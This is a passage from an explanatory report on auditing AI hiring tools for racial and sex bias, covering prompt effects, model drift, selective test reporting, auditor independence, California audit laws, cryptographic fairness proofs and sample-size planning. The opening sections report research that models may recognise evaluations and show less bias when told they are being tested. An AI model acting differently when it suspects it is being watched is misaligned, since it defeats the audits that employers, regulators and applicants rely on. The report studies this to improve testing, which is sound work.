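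It's less clear whether recognition changed the models' decisions. They ranked the applications equally in every list of identical applications, but they also did so when only a hobby differed, and equal ranks are the sensible answer for equal candidates. Lukk considers a similar explanation for the equal shares in his study. He also considers that the models may have learned in training how to answer this kind of test.

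Research on a different kind of bias gives stronger evidence that recognising a test can change a model's answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how far models' answers lean towards their own values. This bias fell greatly in almost all the models when the prompt included a note identifying it as part of an evaluation. Without the note, most models showed little sign of suspecting a test. Other models may react differently, and racial bias may not fall by the same amount.

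It is also hard to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that a question designed to reveal this in one model can do little better than guessing when used on another model. The ranking of models by recognition can also change depending on where researchers get the ordinary conversations they mix in with the tests. An auditor therefore can't use one recognition rate to correct a bias result. It is more useful to make the test resemble ordinary work, with realistic CVs and the employer's real prompt.

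### Adding realistic context

A realistic prompt can change the result considerably. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) began with a simple hiring test that used real CVs, changed the names, and told the models not to discriminate. Four open models selected Black and white candidates for interviews at rates that differed by at most about two percentage points.

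The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

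The gap also depended on how the commercial models answered. It appeared when they replied only "yes" or "no" and disappeared when they first reasoned step by step. It returned when the researchers told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. If an employer tested the step-by-step version and later added the 10% rule, its report would show no gap but would not cover the prompt it was now using.

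Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal their bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed, and none of the explanations mentioned either attribute. Removing names doesn't fully prevent bias, since the open models also preferred candidates with links to historically Black colleges.

The researchers had more success when they changed the open models' internal calculations. They found patterns that corresponded to race and gender and adjusted them to a neutral midpoint. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting they tested, although one model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't make such changes.

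Adding one field to a prompt can also change which workers get a good review. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models assess call-centre workers from 3,000 real transcripts. Changing details that should have been irrelevant reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no judgments, depending on the model. When the prompt included a worker's past performance scores, the figure reached 16.4%. These figures don't measure discrimination, because they count reversals in both directions and many of the details had nothing to do with protected traits.

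The employer may not control the whole prompt, because vendors often add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each request. *Position is Power* (2025) finds that system prompts can introduce bias and recommends including them in audits. If the vendor keeps its system prompt secret, the auditor can still test the finished product but needs to know when the vendor changes the prompt.

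### Bias across model generations

The direction of bias can differ between models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They built pairs of applications for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model made yes-or-no decisions on 24,024 pairs.

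GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, gave the two names different answers in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. That is larger than the 1.6-point gap in the field experiment with 83,000 applications. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, and seven still did after a strict correction for multiple tests.

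| Model | Release | Gap in positive decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | No significant gap |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | No significant gap |

The results by sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. An employer using one of these models would have a legal problem whichever group the model favoured, because US law also protects white and male applicants from disparate treatment.

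Gao and colleagues think changes in how developers train models to behave well could explain the reversal. But their panel includes only one model from 2023, so the study is much better evidence that models differ than that the whole industry changed direction. A buyer also can't assume that newer models are fairer. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, on the stereotypes in the characters they invented. Bias often fell in one version and rose again in a later one, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

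### How the hiring studies fit together

Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is compatible with the gaps that Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and Marks found, because the studies differed in models, prompts and precision. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with a simple prompt, and found large gaps only when they added company details or the 10% rule. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't add such details, so their study can't show whether newer models would respond to them the same way.

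An average over several models can also hide a gap in one of them. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 397B, one of Vohra and Ravikiran's five models, favoured Black names by 1.04 points. If the other four had no bias, the average gap in a yes-or-no test would be about 0.2 points, which is at the edge of the range Vohra and Ravikiran reported. Both findings could therefore be correct.

The three studies make it reasonable to expect small name effects from recent models with simple prompts. They don't justify assuming the same of a particular employer's system, which may have a long prompt about the company, a strict limit on interviews and a model that none of the researchers tested.

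### A changed model and a replaced one

Even a test of the employer's exact prompt can go out of date if the provider changes the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated the same test over 13 months, making 248,400 calls to models from five providers. In each call, a model read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitches in each comparison differed only in the founder's name and university.

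Facchini distinguishes two kinds of change. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it runs, for example through new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with the same model but a new safety filter. In *product drift*, the provider retires the model or serves a different one under the same name. Google did this in October 2026, when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

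Of the four models Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the company that hosted DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used.

GPT-4.1's preferences changed between 2025 and 2026, although the model's name and the prompts stayed the same. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities such as Harvard and Oxford an average of €16,950 more than founders from less prestigious ones. In 2026 the difference was €12,966. Its preference for French names over white American ones disappeared. If its preferences had not changed, a shift this large in the overall pattern would occur by chance about five times in a thousand.

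The evidence for a change in any single preference is weaker, since none of the changes passed the study's strictest test on its own. Facchini also didn't record in 2025 which model had actually answered, so the cause could be either kind of drift. But when he tested GPT-4.1 again five weeks after the 2026 test, the preference for elite universities was almost the same, which makes random variation a less likely explanation for the change over the year.

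All 16 runs of the main test, including those with the successors to retired models, showed a preference for elite universities, but the size and form of that preference varied. DeepSeek's old model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, when it invested, gave them €30,435 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the preference had shrunk.

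A preference for elite universities isn't illegal in itself, and Facchini chose it because it was large enough to follow over time. But the models also favoured female founders in every run. For DeepSeek, this preference rose from 0.19 standard deviations in the old model to 0.54 in the new one, so a sex discrimination audit of the old model would have gone out of date too.

Facchini suggests that regulators could audit a whole class of models instead of one, because the preference for elite universities persisted across all of them. This would work less well for race, because Gao and colleagues found a gap favouring white names in one OpenAI model and Black names in a later one. A regulator therefore can't assume that racial bias carries over to a successor. Even a bias that persists can change in size, which can affect whether a model meets a legal threshold such as the four-fifths rule.

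### Notice periods and yearly audits

Facchini also examined what the companies say about how much warning they give before they retire a model.

| Company | Stated minimum notice | Notice for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement announced |
| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known |
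| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

These notice periods apply to ordinary releases, and some companies give less notice for previews or specialised versions. OpenAI and Mistral both gave less notice than their own policies stated. OpenAI's policy allows this for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't say whether either applied. None of the contracts that Facchini read guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes.

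New York City's law lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year. Suppose an auditor tests a hiring tool in January. In May, the provider retires the underlying model and the tool's vendor switches to the successor. If the city still regards the tool as the same one, the employer could use an unaudited model for the next eight months.

Three months' notice would be enough to prevent this. The vendor could run the old and new models on the same CVs before switching, and an auditor could repeat the bias test on the new one. The law would need to require an audit whenever the model changes, as well as every year.

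Version drift is harder to deal with because the provider may not announce it. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can alter a model's output. Anthropic promises that its fixed versions will stay the same, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. An employer that runs an open model on its own computers avoids both kinds of drift because it decides when anything changes.

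### Choosing the test that looks best

A developer can exploit the variation between tests by running several reasonable ones and publishing the one with the best result. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on four kinds of writing task about Christian and Muslim men and women. When the model continued a story, it used stereotyped words often enough to exceed a 5% limit for all four groups. It stayed below the limit for all four when it wrote a memo for a human resources department, so a developer could publish the memo result alone without saying anything false.

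The developer can also exploit chance variation between tests. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 37.5% of women in the long run, an impact ratio of 0.75. In a test on 200 men and 200 women, the measured ratio would reach 0.8 about 29% of the time. If the developer ran five such tests on different applicants and published only the best result, it would have about an 82% chance of reporting a ratio of at least 0.8.

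Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, warn that a firm searching for the least discriminatory model may pick one that looks fair on its test data but not among real applicants. They named the problem after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. The search is worth encouraging because it may find a less harmful model, but the winning score should not be used as evidence of how that model will behave. The developer needs to test the model again on applicants whose data was not used to choose it.

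There is good evidence of selective testing in general rankings of AI models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some developers privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots, and published only the best. According to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release. These rankings measure quality rather than discrimination, but a developer whose sales depend on a good impact ratio has a similar incentive to test selectively.

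A reader can't correct a published result for selection without knowing how many tests the developer ran. Even that number may not be enough, because versions of the same model tend to get similar scores. Meta's 27 versions therefore gave it less chance of getting a high score by luck than 27 unrelated models would have. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* estimates that the 27 versions were equivalent to 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar they were.

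Vladimirova and colleagues propose "Fairness Cards", standard forms on which developers would state their prompts, settings and measures, and how they counted refusals to answer. The cards would make it much easier for others to repeat a test. But a developer could accurately report the test with the best results and leave out those with worse results. To prevent that, the developer would have to register its test plan before seeing any results, or let someone else choose the test.

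### Testing continuously

An employer can't prevent a provider from changing a model, but it can check for changes. It could run the same several hundred CVs through the system every week and compare the scores with those from the last full audit. If the scores changed more than they normally do between runs, the employer would repeat the name swaps. This would cost very little for a model that gives scores, and it could detect changes the provider never announced.

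The employer should also test whenever it knows that something has changed. Facchini recommends treating a retirement notice or a redirect to another model as a reason for a new audit. He also recommends using fixed model versions where they exist, recording which model answered each request, and keeping the exact prompt. Without the prompt, an employer that saw different results a year later couldn't tell whether the model or the test had changed.

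Frequent testing increases the risk of false alarms, but statistical methods can control it. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites one by Chugg and colleagues that limits the overall chance of a false alarm across repeated checks. The paper warns that a procedure can reach definite conclusions more often but also be wrong more often. An employer that wants fast warnings will therefore have to investigate some false alarms.

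Testing a model on a fixed set of CVs can reveal a change in the model but not in the people who apply. If more people with career breaks apply, the impact ratio for women could fall while every score on the fixed set stays the same. The employer still needs to monitor selection rates among its real applicants.

In Europe, the seller of a high-risk hiring tool will have to monitor it for as long as it is in use. But Facchini notes that the EU AI Act sets no notice period for changes to a general-purpose model inside such a tool. The seller would have to negotiate a notice period with the model's provider, and the standard contracts Facchini read don't include one.

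## Who carries out and checks the audit

Letting an outsider choose the tests would stop a developer from publishing only its best result. But an outsider who depends on the developer for fees may hesitate to report a bad result, and one with too little access may never find it. Anyone who wants the law to rely on test results therefore has to say who should produce them and who can check them.

### Who pays and who sees the results

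| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who normally sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment, as for hiring tools in the EU | The provider | The provider | The provider, and authorities that ask |
| Hired auditor, as in New York City | The employer or vendor | The employer or vendor | The client, with a summary for the public |
| Registered auditor, as in California from 2029 | Usually the audited company | Usually the audited company, from a state register | The audited company |
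| Independent research | A university or outside funder | The researchers | Anyone, once the researchers publish |

A company's own staff know the tool best and can test it whenever it changes, but nobody outside can tell whether they reported everything. A hired auditor is more independent, especially where the law bars auditors from having a financial interest in the client, as New York's does, but a client that gets a bad report can still hire someone else next year.

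Pymetrics funded one of the best-known audits of this kind. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University examined the company's source code and seven of its models, and published the results in 2021 with pymetrics employees as co-authors. They checked whether the software applied the four-fifths rule correctly before a model went into use, and whether the models used race or sex as an input. They didn't check whether the company's games predicted good work, or how real applicants for each job fared. The favourable result is therefore compatible with the adverse impact that other researchers found in individual jobs in 2026.

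pymetrics gave the 2021 team better access than most outsiders get, partly because the two sides had agreed on what the audit would cover. Researchers with their own funding can ask whatever they like, but companies seldom have a duty to answer. The Cornell students who searched for New York's audit reports could see only what employers had posted.

Pooled funding could make hired auditors less dependent on their clients. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, quotes the AI developer Anthropic proposing this in the context of catastrophic risks from advanced models. For hiring tools, every vendor could pay into a fund and a regulator could assign the auditors, so no vendor could pick a lenient one.

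Even outside evaluators may need help from the company whose model they are testing. The nonprofit METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate a security incident involving OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of state senator Jerry McNerney. Testing a hiring tool by changing applicants' names costs so little that an auditor could easily refuse free credits.

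### California's rules for auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

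Registered auditors may accept a reasonable fee from the company they audit. They may not audit systems they helped to build, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the subject of the audit. Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars this only while they are working on the audit.

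Registration is weaker than a licence that requires an exam. Auditors must describe their methods and list any credentials, but the agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer a case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following those of their own profession. The auditor gives its report to the client, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it.

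CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes the second law, which creates a higher, voluntary status for auditors with proven expertise, called "independent verification organizations". The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. These organizations can charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the results. The law does not require any company to hire one.

Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In suits over personal injury or property damage, an early draft would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. The final law doesn't create that presumption for a passed audit, so a rejected applicant who sued wouldn't have to overcome it.

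Ordinary bias audits probably fall outside both laws. Both define a covered audit as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" necessary for compliance with state law. An auditor who calculates impact ratios is measuring outcomes rather than controls, and California's employment rules don't require bias testing. An auditor who reviewed an employer's whole programme for complying with discrimination law would have a harder time arguing that the register didn't apply. In June 2026, SB 813 still covered any audit of whether an AI system complied with state law, which would have included many more bias audits. An audit done only to satisfy New York City's law would fall outside the final definition because it doesn't assess compliance with California law.

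A third bill, AB 1018, targeted discrimination much more directly. The Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a 2025 version that would have required developers to evaluate disparate impact and have an independent auditor check their compliance. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) reports that amendments in August 2026 narrowed the bill substantially, and GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) showed no final vote as of 1 September. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed several chatbot bills by mid-September. Two chatbot bills pending that summer called for yearly independent audits of chatbot safety rather than hiring.

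Business groups had told the legislature that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards and resources. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection inferred that earlier audit requirements had failed mainly because nobody had settled who could carry out audits and how. On that view, California has sensibly started with the auditors. But the state has no general requirement for bias audits, so the register may have little effect on hiring tools.

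### What an auditor can see

An independent auditor still needs access, and each level of access answers different questions.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Whether changing a name or a career break changes the output | Selection rates among real applicants |
| Logs of real decisions | Selection rates for each job at the cut-off in use, and how often recruiters overrule the tool | Whether a name caused a decision |
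| Weights and training records | Why the model treats a detail as it does, and whether the developer rejected a less harmful version | How employers use the model |

An auditor who only sends queries can't be sure which model is replying. *NanoZK* (2026) points out that providers can substitute cheaper models, reduce a model's numerical precision or return stored answers. A dishonest vendor could recognise the auditor's account and send its requests to a fairer model.

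Logs have a different weakness, because the company compiles them and can leave applicants out. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 men and 350 women get interviews. The selection rates are 50% for men and 35% for women, so the impact ratio is 0.70. If the company leaves 200 rejected women out of the log, the women's rate rises to 43.75% and the ratio to 0.88. The auditor should therefore compare the log with a separate count, such as the number of confirmation emails sent to applicants.

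Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to calculate its output. An auditor who has them can use the searches and proofs described earlier, which aren't possible through queries alone. Training records can show whether the developer tested a version with a smaller gap and dropped it, which is relevant to the last step of a disparate-impact claim. But an employer that rents a commercial model has neither the weights nor the records, so it can't give them to an auditor.

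California's AB 1405 requires auditors to report material gaps in their access but gives them no right to demand more access. An Illinois bill on advanced AI models would give auditors all the materials they reasonably need. A bias audit law could give auditors the same right to logs and training records.

### How auditors learn race and sex

Even with a complete log, an auditor can't calculate impact ratios without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. The simplest method is to ask applicants, but many don't answer. European employers may never have asked about ethnicity, since EU law limits the use of such data.

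Missing answers about race can distort the ratio, and may have done so in the pymetrics data. Suppose an employer interviews 500 of its 1,000 white applicants and 380 of its 1,000 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.76. Only half of each group states their race, and among those who do, the employer interviews 250 white and 215 Black applicants, so the measured ratio is 0.86. A larger pool with the same pattern would produce the same error. The auditor could reduce the problem by surveying applicants after the decision and promising not to show the employer their answers.

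The alternative is to estimate race from names and addresses, which New York forbids and Colorado's draft insurance rules would have allowed. The usual US method begins with the racial breakdown of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts for where people of each race live:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

For example, 60% of people with an applicant's surname might be white and 40% Black, and the applicant's neighbourhood might be home to 0.01% of the country's white people and 0.04% of its Black people. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for white and 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 for Black, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 0.016 out of 0.022, or 73%. If the auditor labels everyone with this surname and neighbourhood Black, about 27% of the labels will be wrong.

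Random errors of this kind make a gap look smaller. If p is the share of people labelled Black who really are Black, and q is the share of people labelled white who really are white, then

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × true gap

Suppose the true selection rates are 50% for white applicants and 35% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. With p at 0.7 and q at 0.9, the auditor would measure 48.5% and 39.5%. The measured gap would be 9 points instead of 15, and the ratio would be 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold. An auditor who knew p and q could recover the true gap by dividing 9 by 0.6, which is p + q − 1, but estimating p and q requires a sample of applicants whose race is known.

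The correction also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the decisions, which may not be true. Suppose a tool marks down applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods. It selects 30% of the Black applicants who live there, 44% of other Black applicants and 50% of white applicants. If the two groups of Black applicants are the same size, the true ratio is 0.74. An auditor who identified only the first group as Black and left out the second would report 0.60.

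Estimated race can therefore make a tool look better or worse than it is. Auditors can reasonably use it to decide which tools need a closer look, but a ratio near 0.8 based on it is weak evidence for or against bias. Religion and disability are even harder to estimate.

### Proving fairness without revealing the model

Vendors often refuse access because they want to keep their models secret, so cryptographers have proposed letting them prove a result without revealing the model. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) objects that ordinary audits reveal details of the model, require trust in the auditor and don't guarantee that the company uses the same model for everyone. Its system combines a *commitment* with a *zero-knowledge proof*. A commitment is a short code calculated from the model's weights. It reveals nothing about them, but the company can't later find different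 weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret data gave a stated result, without revealing the data.

For a bank that uses a model to decide on loans, the procedure has four steps.

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model before anyone applies.
2. An applicant sends their details and receives a decision with a number, ε. Anyone whose other details differ from the applicant's by no more than ε must get the same decision, whatever their race or sex.
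3. To find ε, the bank tries every combination of protected traits. For each one, it works out how far the other details could move before the decision changed, and it takes the smallest distance. If the distances for three racial groups were 4, 3 and 5, ε would be 3.
4. The bank proves that it calculated ε correctly from the committed model, and the applicant's software checks the proof.

The bank reports a slightly lower value than the true ε because that is easier to prove. On a standard set of German credit records, each certificate took 1.17 minutes on average. The models were small neural networks that process tables of data. The certific

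 does not cover selection rates.

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents OATH, a system for dealing with gaps between groups. The model's owner commits to the model and a set of calibration data, adjusts the model's thresholds to reduce the gap, and proves that the gap on those data is as small as a standard correction method would make it. The auditor learns nothing about the weights or the training data.

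The same commitment could show that the deployed model is the one that was audited. A vendor would use it in the audit and again for each real decision, to prove that the committed model had produced the applicant's score. For a language model, the commitment would also have to cover the prompt, which a vendor could change without changing the weights. The employer's cut-off and the recruiter's choice would still need ordinary records.

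### Whether this works for language models

Nobody appears to have published a proof of fairness for a language model as large as those employers use. *FairZK* (2025) took 343 seconds to prove the fairness of a model with 47 million weights. It saved time by using the weights and summary information about the inputs instead of running the model on a data set. But even a fairly small language model has 7 billion weights, about 150 times as many as the model in *FairZK*.

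*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest attempt, a system designed to prove test results for language models. The auditor first says what the test will measure, and the developer then commits to the model. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model and proves the result.

One of the proposed measures is the difference between a model's average error on texts about two groups. A model could do equally well on both and still lead to unequal decisions, as with the summaries that had nearly equal ROUGE scores. The auditor of a hiring tool would need to specify the difference in scores or decisions instead.

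Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a model with 13 billion weights would take 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens, after about half an hour to make the commitment. For an audit with 368 name swaps, the vendor would have to prove 736 results, which would take about 27 hours if done one after another. A vendor could manage that once a year. But the researchers reached the 131-second figure by adding up times for the main parts of the calculation, using artificial inputs, and they reported no fairness result for any model.

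Proofs are feasible for larger models if the vendor proves only part of each calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided one run of Llama 2 70B into 163 parts and proved five of them, the first and last plus three chosen at random. The proof took 21 minutes. If one of the other 161 parts was false, the check had a 1.9% chance of including it. It would take 37 independent checks to have an even chance of catching a vendor that falsified one such part every time. Their system does not guarantee that the weights stay secret, and they did not test fairness.

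These systems also prove results for a simplified copy of the model, because exact proofs about ordinary computer arithmetic take a lot of computation. In a test by Lim and Yong, the copy and the original chose the same next token about 85% of the time. A proof about the copy might therefore not hold for the model that scores applicants, unless the vendor also uses the copy to score them.

Secure hardware is a more practical option for now. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran tests inside a protected part of a processor that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. The developer loads the model and the auditor loads the test, and neither sees the other's material. The hardware then signs a record that ties the result to that exact model. When people use the model later, a similar record shows that their answer came from the tested model.

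The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B at about two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. Newer hardware should be much faster. Its tests covered general knowledge, summaries and toxic replies, but an auditor could instead load prompts that differ only in a person's name. Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, which isn't necessary with cryptographic proofs.

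Neither approach can verify that the data are accurate and complete. In OATH, the model's owner supplies the calibration data. A company could leave out the 200 rejected women in the earlier example and produce a valid proof of a gap much smaller than the real one, so the auditor would still have to check the data against the actual number of applicants.

An auditor can also check whether the vendor has swapped the model without using cryptography, by sending invented CVs through the employer's ordinary application page at unannounced times. If the vendor can't tell these from real applications, it can't use a fairer model only for them. The auditor would need the employer's permission and access to the resulting scores, which it could then compare with those from the audit.

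## What evidence would justify relying on a result

Even an independent auditor with full access has to decide which tests to run and how much data is enough. Suppose a retailer uses a language model to score CVs from 0 to 100 for six jobs, and interviews everyone who scores 70 or more. Half the warehouse applicants reach 70, but only one in ten accounting applicants does. About 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for the warehouse job each year, and about 400 of each apply for the accounting job.

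No official body appears to have published a complete standard for the evidence such an employer should hold. Statisticians, hiring researchers and government institutes have each proposed parts of one, and together these parts describe a usable file of evidence.

### The claim and the job it covers

The first item in the file is the exact claim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of governments that includes the US, the UK and the EU, tells evaluators to decide why they are testing, define precisely what they will measure, and state what they are leaving out. "The tool is fair" fails on all three counts. The retailer needs at least two claims for its warehouse job, because the law has two doctrines:

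- For disparate treatment, replacing a man's name with a woman's changes the share of CVs that reach 70 by less than one percentage point.
- For disparate impact, women who applied between January and December got interviews at between 0.80 and 1.25 times the men's rate.

Neither claim covers the accounting job, older applicants, or whether high scorers make better warehouse workers. The file should list these gaps. In its draft guidance on testing language models, the US standards agency NIST similarly asks evaluators to report their margins of error and not to overgeneralize, according to Smith (2026), *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

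Each job needs its own claim, since the pymetrics data showed that a vendor's overall ratio can hide adverse impact in single positions. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) gives readiness criteria for language models that screen CVs, and it treats readiness as a property of the whole configuration: the model, prompt, form of answer, screening rules and permissions. A vendor's report on the same model with another employer's prompt would therefore be background information for the retailer, and couldn't replace a test of the retailer's own configuration.

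Official guidance helps with method but wasn't written for bias audits. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation aim. The international guidance mainly concerns what models can do. It leaves out "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, although bias tests are closer to that type of evaluation.

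### How many applicants a test needs

An audit that finds no gap is worth little if it had too few applicants to find one. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning the sample. For two groups of equal size with selection rates s₁ and s₂, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

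The figure 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five.

If the warehouse job selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the top of the fraction is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24), or 3.84. Dividing by 0.10 squared gives about 385 people per group, which the retailer reaches in under five months. If the accounting job selects 10% of men and 8% of women, the impact ratio is also 0.80, but the gap is only two percentage points. The auditor needs about 3,200 people per group, or eight years of applicants.

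A single minimum sample size for every audit would therefore be a mistake. A sample of 400 people per group would be enough for the warehouse job but would miss most real disparities in accounting.

An audit needs more people in total when the groups differ in size. If only one warehouse applicant in ten were Black, and the rates were 50% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants, the auditor would need about 2,100 people, 210 of them Black. With groups of equal size, 770 people would be enough.

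The auditor also needs a larger sample if the law tolerates a small gap. Singh and colleagues let the auditor test whether a gap exceeds a stated tolerance instead of whether it exceeds zero. To show that a true 10-point gap exceeds a 5-point tolerance, the retailer's auditor would need about 1,540 people per group, four times as many as before.

Name swaps are easier to scale up because the auditor can create more pairs, but the number of CVs matters too. NIST's *New Report* (2026) separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and warns that the two need different margins of error. If the auditor tests 50 pairs of names on each of 20 CVs, the 1,000 results may show very precisely how the model treats those 20 CVs and still be a poor guide to how it will treat the next applicant's CV. NIST also demonstrates a statistical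 model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In a CV test, the same method could separate CVs whose scores really depend on the name from those whose scores vary at random.

### Why "no significant difference" is weaker evidence

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no gap unless the data contradict this, so an employer can pass by testing too few people to detect one. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend an equivalence test, which presumes that the gap is unacceptable unless the company shows otherwise. They developed their audit rules for insurance prices and say the framework extends to hiring.

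The test needs a margin. Huang and Hooker turn the four-fifths rule into one by requiring the impact ratio to lie between 0.80 and 1.25, so that neither group's rate is less than four-fifths of the other's. Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, which makes the band symmetrical, from −0.223 to +0.223. For selection rates, a standard approximation for the 90% confidence interval is

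ln(s₂/s₁) ± 1.645 × √[(1 − s₁)/(n₁s₁) + (1 − s₂)/(n₂s₂)]

The employer passes if the whole interval lies inside the band and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which Huang and Hooker say doesn't count as a pass. With a 90% interval, a tool exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing.

These examples show how the two tests can disagree.

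| Applicants in each group | Men and women selected | Significance test | 90% range for the ratio | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% and 45% | No significant difference | 0.76 to 1.07 | Insufficient information |
| 2,000 | 50% and 45% | Significant difference | 0.85 to 0.95 | Pass |
| 2,000 | 50% and 35% | Significant difference | 0.66 to 0.74 | Fail |

In the first row, an employer could truthfully report no significant difference, although the data are compatible with a ratio of 0.76. In the second row, the larger sample shows that a gap exists but is within the margin. Collecting more data would make this employer fail a significance test but pass an equivalence test.

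Equivalence tests can need a lot of people. If the warehouse job's true rates are 50% and 45%, a ratio of 0.90, Huang and Hooker's planning formula gives about 990 people per group for an 80% chance of passing, which is one year of applicants. At rates of 10% and 9%, which have the same ratio, the accounting job would need about 8,500 per group, or 21 years of applicants.

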